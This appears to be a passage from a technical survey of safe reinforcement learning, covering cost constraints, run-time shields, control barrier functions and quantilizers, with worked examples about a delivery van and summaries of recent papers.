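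In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) separated the effect of the extra state information from that of the constraint. They trained a simulated car to reach goals with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Some versions limited the average cost. Others limited the average excess, E[max(0, C − 25)], where C is the episode's cost, to nearly zero; a limit of exactly zero would be an almost-sure constraint. Each row in the table covers five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

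| Constraint | Remaining budget in state? | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost, trained on many budgets | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Adding the budget to the state made no useful difference on its own. Changing the constraint cut the share of episodes over budget from 32.6% to 0.7%, but also cut the return by 18%. The policy in the last row was trained with a random budget between 0 and 30 in each episode, so an operator can change its budget later without retraining it. It got a higher return than the version trained for a single budget, but nearly one in ten of its episodes went over budget, and the constraint is supposed to allow almost none.

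Moghimi and Ávila Pires also report that their method outperforms its rivals on all sixteen navigation tasks they tried, even when judged on average cost. On the car task, most of the lead must come from the rest of the learning algorithm rather than the stricter constraint, because their own version with a plain average limit achieved a return of 36.7, while the best earlier result they know of within the average budget was 29.08.

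### Cantelli's inequality

A chance constraint is hard to train because so few episodes break the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid counting them. Their method, Canary, uses only the mean μ and the variance σ² of the episode cost. For any limit ℓ above the mean, Cantelli's inequality states that

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If training keeps the right-hand side at or below ε, the chance constraint must hold too.

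The bound can be very loose. Policy B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 196, so for a limit of 10 the bound is 196/(196 + 64) = 0.75, while the true probability is 0.02. The inequality must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, including ones in which some costs are negative. If costs can't be negative, the mean alone gives a tighter bound here, 0.2.

A loose bound rules out acceptable policies. Suppose a third policy costs 20 on 2% of shifts and nothing on the rest, and the company allows the cost to exceed 10 on at most 5% of shifts. The policy meets the chance constraint. Its worst 5% of shifts average 8, so it also meets a CVaR limit of 10. But it fails the Cantelli constraint, because its Cantelli bound is 7.8%, above the 5% limit. Every policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets the CVaR constraint, and every policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets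 the chance constraint.

In return, the mean and variance are easier to estimate. Tangri and Calliess show that as ε shrinks, the indicator and CVaR estimates get noisier relative to their size, while the Cantelli estimate stays stable. That stability requires a cost that most episodes incur, such as battery use. Under policy B, only 2% of shifts incur any cost, so the variance estimate depends on the same few shifts as the indicator. Much of the advantage therefore disappears for rare collisions, which are the main reason to want a chance constraint.

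Canary also relies on state augmentation. To estimate the variance, it needs the average of C², which it builds up step by step. A step with cost c adds c² + 2yc, where y is the cost so far. Three kerbs at a cost of 1 each therefore add 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 9. The policy needs y in its state because the amount the next kerb adds depends on y.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a point robot crossing a field of hazards and a small icy grid. The target was for the cost to exceed its limit in at most 2% of episodes. The table shows the share of episodes over the limit, the reward and the share of 30 training runs that met the 2% target, all measured over the second half of training.

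| Method | Ant with battery | Point robot | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 1,321 / 0% | 51.2% / 69.0 / 0% | 30.8% / 1.00 / 0% |
| CPO with indicator | 3.0% / 203 / 0% | 6.0% / 12.1 / 0% | 4.1% / 0.96 / 7% |
| PPO with CVaR multiplier | 4.8% / 48 / 3% | 4.5% / 7.3 / 47% | 35.4% / 1.00 / 0% |
| CPO with CVaR | 3.8% / 123 / 0% | 1.5% / 6.4 / 87% | 2.0% / 0.93 / 53% |
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 / 100% | 1.1% / 4.0 / 87% | 1.6% / 0.67 / 87% |

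Canary missed the target in 8 of 90 runs. The other methods did worse overall, but the abstract is generous in calling Canary the only one that "reliably satisfies" the constraint in every environment. On the point robot, CPO with CVaR did equally well and earned somewhat more reward, though the difference was within the margin of error.

On the ant and the point robot, Canary earned only about 6% of the reward that unconstrained training earned. But unconstrained training broke the limit in more than half of all episodes, so CPO with the indicator is a fairer comparison. On the ant, it earned 203 and broke the limit in 3.0% of episodes, while Canary earned 81 and broke it in 0.2%. The target was 2%, so Canary gave up some of the reward for more safety than the target required.

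On those two tasks, no Canary run satisfied the Cantelli constraint, but most still met the 2% target because the inequality is so loose. The looseness acted as a safety margin for imperfect training, which may be the best argument for it.

Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would give a much tighter but dangerous bound. For the typical mean and spread on the ant task, the assumption implies that about one episode in a billion will exceed the limit, but the real rate was about one in 500.

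### A separate price in each state

A single Lagrange multiplier applies the same penalty weight to risk in every state. Under a per-state constraint, this tends to make a policy too cautious on an empty road and not cautious enough at a blind junction. A multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs a weight for that state.

Early versions of the multiplier network were unstable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons besides the usual lag in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states that may be safe. And when the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the network gets less data from there and can lose the high multiplier it had learned for that hazard.

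Their method, ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect at once while the multiplier catches up. It also calculates a target price for each state,

target λ(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and trains the network to match it. F(s) is the amount by which the expected future cost from state s exceeds the limit, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the current price is 2 everywhere and ρ is 5. At a junction where the expected cost is 0.3 over the limit, the target rises to 3.5. On a road where it is 0.1 under, the target falls to 1.5.

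On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods tested, and it oscillated less during training than an earlier multiplier network. When the simulated robot moved faster, the learned multipliers rose in the area around each obstacle, as expected if a faster robot takes longer to brake. However, the reported costs are averages over episodes, so they don't show whether every state was safe. Zhang and colleagues also relaxed the limit from zero to an expected future cost of 0.1, because a strict limit made policies too cautious. This limit applies to each state separately, but it is still an average over what could happen from that state, so a state with a 10% chance of one immediate unsafe step would meet it.

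### Harm during training

All of these methods can break their limits early in training. Researchers in safe exploration look for methods that stay within their limits from the first episode, so that a van could learn on real streets.

Without some prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe, including the first one. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume a rough model of the environment with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy stays under budget by some margin in every model the bound allows. Their algorithm draws a set of possible models and accepts only policies that meet a slightly tighter budget in all of them. It also requires the policy to visit states where the model is still uncertain. Data from each episode rules out some possible models, which usually makes more policies acceptable.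 When no acceptable policy would provide enough new information, the algorithm stops exploring and keeps the best acceptable policy.

With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode. The expected cost is still an average over what could happen in the episode, so policy B would qualify on every shift. The algorithm also finds only policies it can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If every driving style between the van's town driving and a good motorway style is unsafe, the algorithm never learns the motorway style.

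The proof also requires one of the sampled models to be very accurate. With episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables and noise of 0.1, that model must match reality to within 0.000005 to keep the tightening below 1 unit of cost. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer samples than the proof requires are enough in practice. In two simulated balancing tasks, their method stayed within its limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car, starting from recorded drives. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its collision limit in three runs, but it used neural networks that the proof doesn't cover.

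Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim to avoid unsafe states throughout training in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They start from a behaviour policy, either a hand-built controller or a network that imitates safe recordings, and assume that it never leaves a safe set of states. The learned policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by e^(Q/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Q is the action's estimated value, and λ here sets how closely the learned policy sticks to the original. Suppose the behaviour policy brakes 70% of the time, coasts 30% and never accelerates, and the values of those actions are 1, 2 and 10. With λ set to 1, the learned policy brakes 46% of the time and coasts 54%. It never accelerates, however high the value of doing so, because the behaviour policy gives that action zero probability.

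This works only to the extent that the assumption holds. Lim and colleagues allow a small chance of unsafe states in practice. Their policies for continuous actions also add Gaussian noise, which gives most actions at least a tiny probability. If a slightly unsafe action has a high estimated value, the reweighting makes the policy choose it more often.

### Averages or individual cases?

The case for average limits is mostly practical, because they are easier to meet and estimate and they reduce reward less. In one task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave a simulated car separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and knocking vases around. With all three set to zero, the car earned a return of about zero and still averaged a cost of 4.3, so a strict limit can produce a policy that is neither useful nor fully safe. Budgets of 15 each raised the return to 14.15 and the average cost to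 12.45. On an easier task, a budget of zero gave a high return with almost no cost, so how much reward a strict limit loses depends heavily on the task.

With any finite cost per injury, a limit on average cost still permits some rate of injuries. A defender of averages could fairly reply that policy B passes only because the company set the cost of hitting someone too low, and that a chance constraint is itself an average limit on an indicator. If the cost were 1,000 instead of 100, B would average 20 and fail. But a policy that hits someone on 0.2% of shifts would then average 2 and pass.

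An average limit is enough for tyre wear or fuel, where one good week makes up for a bad one. It isn't enough for injuries, because later caution doesn't undo them. It also matters who bears the bad cases. Suppose one shift in a hundred goes past the school. The van could exceed a cost of 10 on every one of those shifts and still meet a rule that allows it on 1% of all shifts, so the rule wouldn't protect the children. The same problem can occur when a limit is averaged over a language model's prompts. To prevent it, the company has to apply the limit separately to each street, or to each starting state as a multiplier network does.

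Stricter limits are also harder to verify. If 300 independent test shifts all stay within the limit, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below 1%. It would need about three million such shifts to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

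## How can unsafe actions be blocked while a system runs?

If the company has a model of how the van and the road behave, it can calculate beforehand which actions are dangerous in which states, rather than having to rely on millions of test shifts. A shield can then block those actions as the van drives. Aircraft engineers call a similar arrangement run-time assurance. The shield doesn't need any information about the inside of the policy's network, so the company can retrain the network and keep the same shield.

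In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe shielding as a method that ensures "provable safety". The proof applies only to the shield's model of the environment, so if that model leaves out cyclists, the shield will not stop a van from hitting one.

### Classical shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for blocking unsafe actions while a system runs. An engineer first writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, "never crash" is written G ¬crash, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

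Blocking actions while a system runs can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "never crash". It can't enforce "eventually deliver every parcel", because without a deadline, an undelivered parcel could still be delivered later.

Some rules also depend on the past, such as "after picking up a fragile parcel, drive at walking pace until you deliver it". Software converts such a rule into a small automaton that records the relevant part of the past, and adds that record to the state. In this example, the record is just whether a fragile parcel is on board. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) includes a test in a submarine game where one rule requires the player to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton for that rule has 31 states.

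The next step is to find every state from which the system can no longer be guaranteed to avoid a violation. For example, a van is driving towards a wall on a road divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it lowers its speed by one, holds it or raises it by one, and then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if there are fewer free cells ahead than it has to move.

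The algorithm first removes every state in which all three actions cause a crash. At speed 3 with one free cell, for example, even braking moves the van two cells. It then removes the states in which every action causes a crash or leads to a state it has already removed. At speed 3 with two free cells, the van can brake without hitting the wall, but this leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells, a state the algorithm removed in the first round. The algorithm repeats this step until a round removes nothing, which here is the third round.

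| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | removed, round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | removed, round 1 | removed, round 1 | removed, round 2 | safe | safe |

While the van drives, the shield allows only actions that lead to a safe state. With four free cells and a speed of 2, the van may brake or hold its speed. The shield blocks acceleration because the van would then be at speed 3 with one free cell left, and a crash would be certain. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the van to accelerate, since it would move three cells without hitting anything.

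Every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so the van never crashes in the model. The shield blocks an action only if a crash could no longer be ruled out afterwards, so any policy that already never crashes runs unchanged. Researchers call this permissiveness and measure it by how many safe policies a shield leaves unchanged. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that classical shields are as permissive as possible without giving up any safety.

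That works well only when the van can avoid all risk. If the brakes fail on one step in a million, leaving the van's speed unchanged, a long run of failures is extremely unlikely but possible. The algorithm therefore removes every state in which the van is moving, however far away the wall is, and the shield allows the van only to stand still.

### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. In action masking, the policy chooses from a list of allowed actions that the shield provides. In action replacement, the policy chooses freely and the shield swaps a blocked action for an allowed one.

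Suppose the policy would accelerate with probability 50%, hold its speed with probability 30% and brake with probability 20%, and the shield blocks acceleration. One simple rule is to rescale the other two probabilities to sum to 100%, which gives 60% for holding speed and 40% for braking. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) list other ways to choose a replacement, including a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, and the allowed action that the policy rates highest. Their software supports both masking, which works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask, and replacement, which works with any algorithm but can bias what the policy learns.

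### Control barrier functions

A real van's speed and position vary continuously, so an algorithm can't go through its states one by one. Control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. For a car at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a, a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2a)

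The second term is the car's stopping distance, so h is the number of metres to spare. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 m.

Let u be the car's acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u

The general condition, which Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) use in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, is that dh/dt + α(h) must be at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a rate per second. The spare distance may then shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left, so it never falls below its starting value times e^(−kt) and never becomes negative. Substituting dh/dt gives

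−v − (v/a)u + kh ≥ 0

and solving for u gives the cap

u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

The table shows the cap at 20 m/s when k = 1.

| Distance to obstacle | Metres to spare | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

If the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 35 m, the filter replaces it with −4 m/s², the closest value the cap allows. Choosing the nearest allowed action is called action projection. The cap never requires more braking than the car can produce, because h is never negative and so the right-hand side is never below −a.

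This filter is less permissive than a classical shield. At 35 m the car could safely hold its speed for another half second and then brake fully, but the filter makes it start braking at once. A higher k delays the braking. With k = 2 the cap reaches zero at 35 m instead of 45 m, and with k = 0.5 at 65 m.

The guarantee depends on the value of a. If the road is wet and the true maximum braking is 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the filter would still let it hold that speed at 45 m, where a crash is already unavoidable. The derivation also assumes that the filter adjusts the acceleration continuously. At 25 m, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up 2 m and leaves the car too little room to stop.

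Barrier functions can also enforce deadlines. Yüksel and colleagues designed one to get a robot to places such as a charging station on time throughout its training, even when the charger moves. Their barrier function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a drone flies at 5 m/s, wind can slow it by 1 m/s, and it has 60 seconds to reach a charger 200 m away. The trip takes at most 50 seconds, so the drone has 10 seconds to spare. If the charger can move away at 1 m/s, the distance could grow to 260 m and the trip could take 65 seconds, so the drone should have set off earlier. The method has worked in simulation for robots that can move immediately in any direction. A vehicle that has to steer, such as a van, would need a more conservative barrier function.

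### Allowing a small risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for settings where the outcome of an action is uncertain. A common design calculates the risk of each action, assuming that the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest risk among the available actions.

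Such a shield doesn't limit the total risk, as an example adapted from Heck and colleagues shows. The van passes three junctions. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash or go round with no risk. At the third, the chance of a crash is 10% whatever it does. The company allows a total risk of 20%.

If the van goes round twice, its risk is 10%. If it takes one shortcut, its risk is 19%, which is acceptable. If it takes both, its risk is 27.1%. At the first junction, the shortcut raises the risk from 10% to 19%. If the van gets through, the figures are the same at the second junction. A shield that uses only these figures must allow both shortcuts or block both. To allow exactly one, it has to record whether the van took the first shortcut.

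### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory solves the problem at the three junctions, but not in general. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

The proof uses an example in which roadworks send a van north or south each morning with equal probability. Each road has a shortcut with a 2% chance of a crash and a long way round with none. The limit is a 1% chance of a crash per shift. The van goes north half the time, so a policy that takes only the northern shortcut has a 1% risk and is safe. The same is true of a policy that takes only the southern shortcut. A policy that takes the shortcut whichever way the van is sent has a 2% risk, which is over the limit.

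Suppose the van has gone north and the policy chooses the shortcut. The shield's decision can depend only on what has happened so far, which is the same whether the policy takes only the northern shortcut or takes both. Blocking the shortcut would interfere with the first policy, which is safe, so a fully permissive shield must allow the shortcut. By the same argument, it must allow the southern shortcut when the van goes south. It therefore never blocks the policy that takes both shortcuts, even though that policy's risk is twice the limit.

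The limit covers every way a shift could go, but the shield only has data on the shift that took place. A classical shield avoids this problem because its limit is zero, which applies to each possible shift separately. If no shift may end in a crash, whether the shield should allow the northern road doesn't depend on what the van would have done on the southern one.

One way round the theorem is to make the policy supply the missing information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describes a shield that requires the policy to output, along with each action, how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The first policy would assign 2% to the north and nothing to the south, which averages to the permitted 1%. The policy that takes both shortcuts would need 2% for each, which is over the limit. Hamel-De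 le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe, and that for any safe policy there is an admitted one with nearly the same return. This is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues, whose shields don't receive this information.

The declarations make learning harder, because the policy has to choose a budget for every possible next state as well as an action. Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield, an earlier method of this kind, with a simpler one of their own that sets a risk limit for each step. Both methods were given the true transition probabilities. The simpler method earned more reward on all four tasks (26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs, for example). It allows fewer safe policies in theory, but training produced better ones. Each method missed its safety target on one task, by no more than the margin of error.

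### Pessimistic, optimistic and saturated shields

Without declarations, a shield has to assume something about what the policy would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour there. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the policy has taken:

extra risk = sum over steps of (probability of getting this far) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest risk available)

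The shield allows any action that keeps the total within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. At the three junctions, that allowance is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9. The second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the van gets that far 90% of the time, so the shield correctly blocks it. With the roadworks, however, the allowance is 1 point and each shortcut uses 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the shield allows both and the risk is 2%.

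The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that what the van does on any one shift is consistent with some safe policy. In its conclusion, the paper lists this shield among those that guarantee safety, but it proves only this weaker guarantee and classes the shield as unsafe in its experiments.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy will behave as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows risky actions only once the policy has avoided enough risk to bring the worst case within the limit. At the three junctions the worst case is 27.1%, 7.1 points too high, so the shield always blocks the first shortcut. Going round the first junction lowers the worst case to 19%, and the shield then allows the second shortcut. With the roadworks it blocks both shortcuts, because on either road it assumes that the van would have taken the other shortcut too.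 The shield keeps every policy within the limit but allows much less risk than the company was willing to accept.

A saturated shield is a compromise between the two. It keeps every policy within the limit, and it can't allow one more policy without losing that property. The company could get one by always blocking one shortcut and allowing the other. It could also allow the northern shortcut with probability up to 70% and the southern one with probability up to 30%. Somebody has to choose between these options, because the limit alone doesn't determine whose parcels arrive sooner or which street is exposed to the risk.

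Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that produces a complete one. Instead, they start with a classical shield and extend it using a log of what the policy tried to do. For each entry, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could cause if the shield also allowed that action, and they add the action if the risk stays within the limit. The order of the entries matters because early additions leave less of the permitted risk for later ones.

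The same procedure can run while the system operates. The shield blocks a new risky action the first time and, if the calculation permits, allows it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield within an episode would break the guarantee. Whether the van went north or south that day, the shield would immediately allow the shortcut on that route, so the risk for the day would again be 2%.

### How much do these shields allow?

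Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery grids and a power management problem. They applied the shields to policies that maximised reward and ignored safety, policies that had learned to prefer safe choices, and policies that acted at random. The table gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the policy's actions that each shield allowed. The "fixed margin" shield allows any action whose risk is within a set amount of the lowest available risk, but it provides no safety guarantee.

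| Task, policy and limit | Risk without shield | Classical | Fixed margin | Built while running | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone grid, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 16.0% / 53.8% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Large drone grid, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 19.7% / 73.3% | 20.0% / 74.3% |
| Power management, greedy, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 83.9% | 5.0% / 84.8% |
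| Small drone grid, random, 20% | 96.2% | 0% / 72.2% | 5.2% / 83.9% | 0% / 72.2% | 0% / 72.2% |
| Corridor, greedy, 5% | 12.5% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

The new shields stayed within the limit in every row and often allowed far more than the classical shield. In two rows, the fixed margin allowed more than the new shields and still met the limit. In two others, it had no effect and the risk stayed above the limit. In the corridor, no shield could add anything. The random policy didn't benefit from the new shields either, probably because it seldom repeats itself, so what the shield learns from one episode rarely applies to the next.

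The table is of limited use to a van company for two reasons. It shows the share of allowed actions, not the reward, and a shield could allow 90% of actions while blocking the few that earn any reward. These shields also need the exact transition probabilities of a finite model. The largest model had about 87,000 states, far fewer than a city street would require, although at that size the shields could still check more than 900 actions per second.

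### Shields for an unknown model

Engineers seldom know the exact probabilities, and a shield that relies on estimates can be unsafe. Suppose the van tries a shortcut 1,000 times in a simulator and never crashes. The best single estimate of the risk is zero, so a shield that uses it will treat the shortcut as risk-free. But a 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0 to 0.37%. Having 95% confidence that 1,000 such intervals are all correct requires each to be wider, and this one then extends to 1.05%.

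The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses intervals like these. It calculates each risk as if an adversary had picked the worst probability in every interval. With few samples, the intervals can be so wide that no policy qualifies and the algorithm can't build a shield. More samples narrow the intervals and make the shield more permissive.

The robust shields were tested on a media streaming task, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. They met their safety targets throughout, and with enough samples the policies earned nearly as much reward as with a perfectly known model. Policies with shields that used single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when samples were few or moderate. Each result comes from 15 test episodes in each of three runs. A policy that is safe in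 only 95% of episodes would complete all 45 without a violation about one time in ten, so the case for the robust shield depends more on the proof than on these tests.

The proof covers only the process that produced the samples. Every action has to be tried in every state, including the dangerous ones, which in practice requires a simulator. If the simulator's brakes work better than the real ones, more samples will increase the statistical confidence in the shield's braking estimates without correcting the error.

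Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, learns the safety estimate as it goes. It trains two policies together, a task policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the van took that action and then let the backup policy drive. If this probability is below the limit for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. With a total risk of 5% and shifts of 100 steps, the simplest scheme allows a risk of 0.05% per step. This is usually too cautious, so Goodall and Belardinelli also use a version that subtracts only the immediate risk of each action from the budget and carries the rest forward.

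RECREG has three modes, which differ in where the safety estimate comes from. The table also includes a method from *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026). The method uses data to find a set of states that the system can, with high probability, stay inside for a given number of steps.

| Method | What engineers need | What they get |
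|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Samples of every action in every state of a finite model, and either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each | The limit holds, with a chosen level of confidence in the intervals |
| RECREG, known model | The true transition probabilities and a backup policy that is safe enough from the start | The limit holds from the first episode |
| RECREG, estimated model | The same kind of backup policy, a bound on how soon a danger shows itself, and many visits to every state and action | The limit holds with high probability after those visits |
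| RECREG, no model | The same backup policy and bound, and unlimited training | The limit holds once the estimates have converged |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Known features that determine the transition probabilities linearly, and separate data for each step of the calculation | A fixed set of states passes or fails the safety test, with a chosen level of confidence |

The guarantee can require a very large number of visits to each state-action pair. For a model with 100 states and four actions, where dangers become apparent within ten steps and the estimate may be off by one percentage point, Goodall and Belardinelli's formula gives about 900 million visits per pair, ignoring a constant they don't specify. The guarantee doesn't apply during this early period, when an untrained policy is most dangerous.

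In the paper's experiments, RECREG met its safety target in nearly every small environment, with some shortfalls in the larger ones. Those figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they are weak evidence about harm early on. For the submarine game, where the player has to work from images, RECREG was combined with DreamerV3, a system that learns its own simulation of the environment. The combination got more reward than a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 and an earlier shielding method, with few violations. In that case, the guarantee also depends on the learned simulation being accurate.

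Hashimoto and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only a calculation for one fixed set of states. The proof does not cover a shield that repeatedly reuses the same data to enlarge its safe set, which they describe as a practical template.

### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

A shield changes the reward a policy can obtain, so a policy trained without one may perform poorly when one is added. Suppose the direct route from a depot to a district takes 12 minutes. A shortcut would take 8, and its entrance is 3 minutes from the depot. A policy trained without a shield drives to the entrance. If the company then adds a shield that blocks the shortcut, the van has to return to the depot and take the direct route, so the trip takes 3 + 3 + 12 = 18 minutes. A policy trained with the shield would have learned to take the direct route from the start.

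Shielded training can also be faster. Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every test and learned better in most. Pranger and Könighofer trained policies to cross a slippery grid next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. The shielded policies earned high rewards early and seldom fell in, while the unshielded ones eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second grid, where an opponent patrols a fixed route, the shielded policies soon learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded ones never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

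In grids like these, an unsafe action also ends the attempt or loses reward, so blocking it helps the policy do its task. But a van that earns more by speeding would lose reward under a shield, and would lose more if the shield were too cautious. Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded training with having no shield at all, so their results don't show whether a shield added after training would have worked as well.

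Heck and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing that, because they added shields to policies that had already been trained. On the large drone grid, the classical shield allowed 16.0% of actions from the greedy policy and 98.7% of actions from the policy that had learned to prefer safe choices. On the small grid, the figures were 20.7% and 55.4%. In the corridor, the shield allowed only 2.0% of either policy's actions. So some safety training beforehand can greatly reduce how often a shield steps in, but it doesn't always.

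A policy trained with a shield can come to depend on it. Suppose that whenever the policy accelerates the van towards a wall, the shield brakes instead. If the learning algorithm records the result as the outcome of accelerating, accelerating appears as good as braking, and training does not discourage it. If the shield then fails, the van hits the wall. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a worse case. A learned shield may let some unsafe actions through early in training, and if those earn a high reward, the policy can keep choosing them long after the shield has begun to block them.

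They solve this by recording a value of zero for every action the shield blocks. This assumes that rewards are never negative. If the van lost a point for every minute on the road, zero would be better than any real outcome, and the policy would learn to prefer blocked actions.

Masking avoids that false credit, but the policy never tries a masked action and so gets no evidence that the action is bad. Without the mask, its behaviour near the wall depends on how the network generalises from other situations. If the company improves its model and relaxes the shield, the policy also needs more training to use the newly allowed actions well, because it has no experience of them.

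## How hard should an imperfect objective be optimised?

Unlike a shield or a cost budget, a limit on the optimiser can reduce harms that nobody listed. How much protection it gives depends on how engineers measure the change from the reference policy (for the van, the couriers' driving). A limit on KL divergence, the most common measure, allows more change than it seems to.

### Early stopping, KL penalties and best-of-n

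The simplest method is early stopping, which ends training while the policy is still fairly close to where it started.

A KL penalty makes distance from the reference policy part of the objective. If π₀ is the reference policy, π the trained one and U the score, training maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

Suppose the couriers brake late 10% of the time and the trained van does so 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.2 × log 2 + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04 nats. As in Lim and colleagues' method, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor, here e^(U/β), and rescales. A smaller β therefore lets the score change the probabilities more. Developers of language models use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on the scores of a reward model. The reward model is a second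 network that predicts which answers people prefer.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the reference policy and uses the one with the highest score, leaving the network unchanged. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

A small n also limits harm directly. The chosen candidate is one of the n draws, so its harm can't exceed the total harm of all n. Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the reference policy, even for harms nobody has thought of.

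### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule with the same kind of guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work with the example of a system that must make money on the stock market but whose objective doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative to maximising is the quantilizer, which *when to use quantilization* defines as an agent that picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected score.

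Suppose the couriers choose between four plans for a shift, and the company sets q = 0.2.

| Plan | Parcels | Couriers | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut through the pedestrian precinct | 60 | 1% | 5% | 100% |
| Motorway | 48 | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Ring road | 44 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Usual streets | 40 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The top 20% consists of the first two plans and a third of the ring-road shifts. Dividing those probabilities by 0.2 gives the quantilizer's column. The quantilizer delivers 46.6 parcels on average, compared with the couriers' 42.1, and cuts through the precinct on one shift in twenty.

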